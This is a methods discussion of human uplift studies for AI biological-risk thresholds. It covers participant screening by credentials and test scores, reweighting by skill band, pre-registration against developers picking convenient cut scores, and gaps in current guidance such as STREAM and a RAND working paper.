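Reweighting means averaging the bands' results according to how common each band is in the target population, rather than in the study. Suppose the banded study produces these results, and researchers believe the last column shows each band's share of the target population.

| Test score | Participants | Success without the model | Success with the model | Point uplift | Share of the target population |
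|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 200 | 4% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| 30 to 59 | 200 | 20% | 45% | 25 | 30% |
| 60 or more | 200 | 60% | 75% | 15 | 10% |

Researchers first estimate the uplift in each band by subtracting one success rate from the other. They then multiply each band's uplift by its share of the target population and add the results:

0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.1 × 15 = 12.6 percentage points

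Without reweighting, the average for all 600 participants would be 15.3 points. That is too high because only a third of the participants are in the lowest band, compared with 60% of the target population.

To calculate the uplift ratio, researchers have to average the bands' success rates before dividing. The reweighted rates are 14.4% without the model and 27% with it, which gives a ratio of 1.88. Averaging the three bands' ratios would wrongly give 2.3.

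Reweighting requires participants in every band, and enough of them in the bands that are common in the target population. With 200 people per band, the 95% interval around the 12.6-point estimate runs from about 6.8 to 18.4. If the study had only 20 people in the lowest band, the margin of error would grow from about 6 points to 14, because that band accounts for 60% of the weighted estimate.

Reweighting requires only an estimate of uplift for each band, and the interval around the average reflects the uncertainty in those estimates. The study does not have to show that uplift differs between bands, which would take far more people.

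It also assumes that participants in a band respond to the model as members of the target population with the same scores would. If the participants are much better with chatbots than the target population, the result will still be wrong. Researchers can divide the bands further by skill with AI, but three levels of biology skill and two of AI skill make six bands to fill.

### When nobody knows the target's shares

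The last column of the table is the largest problem, because nobody has measured how threat actors' test scores are distributed, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Researchers can instead calculate the result under several assumptions about that distribution and report the range.

| Assumed target population | Shares (low, middle, high) | Point uplift (95% interval) | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
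| Nearly all beginners | 80%, 15%, 5% | 9.3 (3.3 to 15.3) | 2.01 |
| Mostly beginners | 60%, 30%, 10% | 12.6 (6.8 to 18.4) | 1.88 |
| Mostly people with basic skills | 20%, 70%, 10% | 20.2 (11.2 to 29.2) | 1.97 |
| Mostly skilled people | 10%, 40%, 50% | 18.1 (9.9 to 26.3) | 1.47 |

The best estimates range from 9.3 to 20.2 points. Apart from sampling error, the average must lie between the lowest band's 6 points and the middle band's 25, whatever each band's share.

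A company can also work out which assumption would change its decision. Suppose it plans to add safeguards if uplift reaches 10 points, and assumes that 10% of the target population is in the highest band. The uplift estimate then falls below 10 points only if more than about 74% of the target population is in the lowest band. People can debate whether that is plausible without agreeing on an exact distribution.

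Credentials can narrow the range of plausible skill levels among threat actors. If a framework covers people with undergraduate STEM degrees, researchers could give the screening test to a random sample of these graduates and use the scores to estimate the share at each skill level. They would still have to assume that graduates who want to attack are about as skilled as other graduates, but that assumption is easier to examine than a guess about threat actors in general.

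### A protocol for "basic technical background"

The following invented protocol uses a harmless laboratory task to study Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. The phrase is interpreted here as setting a minimum for participants' credentials and a maximum for their competence. The protocol is mainly a test-to-admit design, but it keeps people whose credentials and test scores disagree.

Before recruiting participants, researchers try the tests on about 60 people whose skill they already know, such as arts graduates, recent engineering graduates and laboratory staff. They use the results to set the cut scores. They then file the eligibility rule, the main measure and the planned analysis with an outside body.

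Researchers advertise through employment agencies and adult education colleges as well as universities. The advertisement invites people of all skill levels and offers a few places to skilled applicants at the same pay, so that they have less reason to hide their skills. Suppose 600 people fill in a form about their degrees, courses, jobs, hobbies and use of chatbots. Staff exclude 60 without testing them because they have worked in biology laboratories for years.

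**Knowledge test.** The other 540 take a supervised test with 15 easy questions and 15 hard ones. The easy questions cover general technical skills, such as converting units, reading a graph and following written instructions. The hard ones require specialised biology. Applicants meet the minimum if they have a STEM degree or a similar record of study or work. Those without one stay in for now if they pass the easy questions. Researchers exclude 110 people who have no such record and fail the easy questions, and 90 who do too well on the hard questions.

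**Work sample.** The remaining 340 spend an hour measuring and diluting food colouring, then work out why a prepared mixture came out the wrong shade. Researchers exclude the 60 who perform as well as the laboratory staff did in the pilot. Another 40 lose interest, which leaves 240.

Someone who exceeds the maximum on either test is too skilled for the main study. This rule excludes some people who know a lot of biology but have poor laboratory technique. Researchers who care only about manual skill could ignore the hard questions and use only the work sample to decide who is too skilled.

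Of the 240 people, 180 have a basic technical background according to both their record and their answers to the easy questions. For the other 60, only one of the two indicates such a background.

| Applicant | Record | Tests | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent engineering graduate | STEM degree | Passes the easy questions, below both maximums | Include in the main result |
| Biology graduate who has worked in insurance for twelve years | STEM degree | Fails the easy questions | Admit, but report separately |
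| Shop assistant who reads a lot of popular science | No technical study or work | Passes the easy questions, below both maximums | Admit, but report separately |
| Hobbyist with four years in a community laboratory | Similar to technical work | Does as well as the laboratory staff | Exclude from the main study and offer a skilled place |

The insurance worker fits the framework as read here, so leaving her out of the main result is a cautious choice. The main result then covers only people who have a basic technical background on both readings. Readers who disagree with this choice can use the result for everyone admitted.

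**Random assignment.** Researchers divide the 240 people into four groups by whether their record and test score agree and by how much they have used chatbots. Within each group, they take people four at a time and randomly give two of them access to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this kind of blocked assignment for studies with fewer than 500 participants.

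Researchers then publish the screening rule, the number of people excluded at each step, and the credentials and test scores of participants with and without the model. The main findings might look like this.

| People included | Success without the model | Success with the model | Point uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and easy questions agree | 18 of 90 (20%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 20 (7 to 33) |
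| Everyone admitted | 21 of 120 (17.5%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 17.5 (7 to 28) |

The choice of reading makes little difference here. If the two results had led to different decisions about safeguards, the company would have to explain which people it believes its framework covers.

In a study for OpenAI's threshold, which requires a "relevant" technical background, researchers might report the engineering graduate separately.

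### Testing before a release

A company with a model ready for release may object that it has no time for this screening. At ten people per session and four sessions a day, the 340 work samples would take eight and a half working days, on top of the pilot and the knowledge test.

Screening doesn't involve the model, so researchers can recruit and test people while the developer is still training it, then start the main study as soon as a version is ready. Paskov and colleagues report that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion, during which both the model and the question can change. Two weeks of screening adds modestly to that time, and screening before the model is ready avoids most of the delay.

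A company that often releases models could keep a panel of people it has already tested. Their scores would go out of date as they took courses or practised with chatbots, so researchers would have to retest anyone who had waited several months. Nobody could serve twice as a novice on the same task, so the panel would also need a steady supply of new members.

If a release can't wait, the company can screen by records alone and give participants a 20-minute knowledge test on the first morning, before assigning them to groups. The test would show how many unsuitable people got in and let researchers report results by score, but it wouldn't keep those people out.

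### Choosing a cut score to suit the result

A more serious worry is that a developer could choose the cut score that makes its model look safest. In the three-band example, the same model would show an uplift of 6 points in a study of only people who scored below 30, and 25 points in a study of only people who scored from 30 to 59. A developer that preferred to report ratios could recruit the highest scorers, whose ratio is 1.25, compared with 2.5 for the lowest scorers.

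The obvious safeguard is to fix the screening rule before anyone sees a result. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends setting the exclusion rules and registering the protocol in advance, making the protocol public with a version history, and explaining any later change. In weapons research, a company may have to keep the test questions secret, but it can publish the cut scores and give the questions to a government institute.

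Fixing the rule early prevents a developer from adjusting it after seeing the results, but the developer can still choose a convenient rule at the start. A company that has tested earlier models will have a good idea which people fail whether or not they have help. Independent specialists should therefore set the cut scores from the framework's wording and the pilot, without knowing how earlier participants performed with a model.

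Researchers can show how much the choice of cut score affected the result by repeating the analysis with slightly higher or lower cut scores. In a test-to-admit study, they can check only higher ones, because the people they rejected never attempted the task. A banded design also lets them check lower ones, which is probably the best reason to pay for it when outsiders distrust the developer.

Credential rules are open to the same abuse. A developer that wanted low uplift could require one introductory course and exclude anyone who had taken two. Outsiders might notice this more easily because they know what a course is, but they would still need to know how the participants performed.

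### What current guidance asks about participants

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what AI developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria are for benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a model answers by itself. It gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, in an appendix based on interviews with people who have run them.

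Several of the interviewees found it helpful to use tests or questionnaires to record participants' education, previous experience, familiarity with AI and cognitive traits. But the advice on what to report covers only characteristics like age, education and previous chemical or biological experience, and how researchers defined groups such as "novices", so a developer could follow it fully without publishing a test score.

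The main criteria have a similar gap. When a developer compares a model with human experts, McCaslin and colleagues ask it to report the experts' fields and their education or professional experience. For other comparison groups, they ask for a statement about qualifications, domain knowledge or other relevant characteristics, which could include a test score but doesn't have to.

They do ask when a developer set the scores that would count as evidence of danger, and whether it registered in advance what results would change its conclusion. Asking the same questions about participants' cut scores would be a small addition and would address the worry about convenient rules.

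RAND interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first published in March 2026 that may not have had formal peer review. The version revised in May lists ways to handle differences in participants' skill with AI. Researchers can measure this skill and filter people during recruitment, balance it between groups, offer training or adjust for it afterwards.

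They give no similar list for skill in the subject itself. The discussion of recruitment is mostly about whom researchers can get, such as law students when lawyers cost too much. It also notes that some researchers prefer a smaller, more carefully chosen sample, which reduces variation but may represent the population less well. Practitioners mention reweighting to correct for unbalanced groups or dropouts, not to match a target population. Researchers could apply the methods for AI skill to biology, but the paper doesn't recommend it.

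*Principles and Guidelines*, from May 2026, gives competence tests the largest role. It lists domain knowledge tests among the possible entry criteria and recommends reporting results with and without excluded participants. It also recommends recording both self-reported skill and "objective pre-task performance" before random assignment, because expertise and skill with AI are the characteristics most likely to change the effect. Researchers should then compare their participants with the target population, for the whole sample and for each group.

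None of its 33 guidelines explains how to choose a pass mark or how to make that comparison when nobody can measure the target population. Its creators also acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines improves research.

The emphasis on education in safety reports makes practical sense because readers know roughly what a biology degree is, while a score of 42 out of 100 means nothing to a legislator or journalist. But a summary of degrees can mislead readers because it doesn't show what participants still remember.

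Researchers can make scores easier to understand by describing what participants could do. For example, they might report that 85% could convert units and follow a written procedure, but only 5% could explain an unexpected result. They could also include the average scores of recent biology graduates and laboratory staff from the pilot as familiar comparisons. Reporting participants' degrees alongside their scores would also show how often credentials and test results disagreed.
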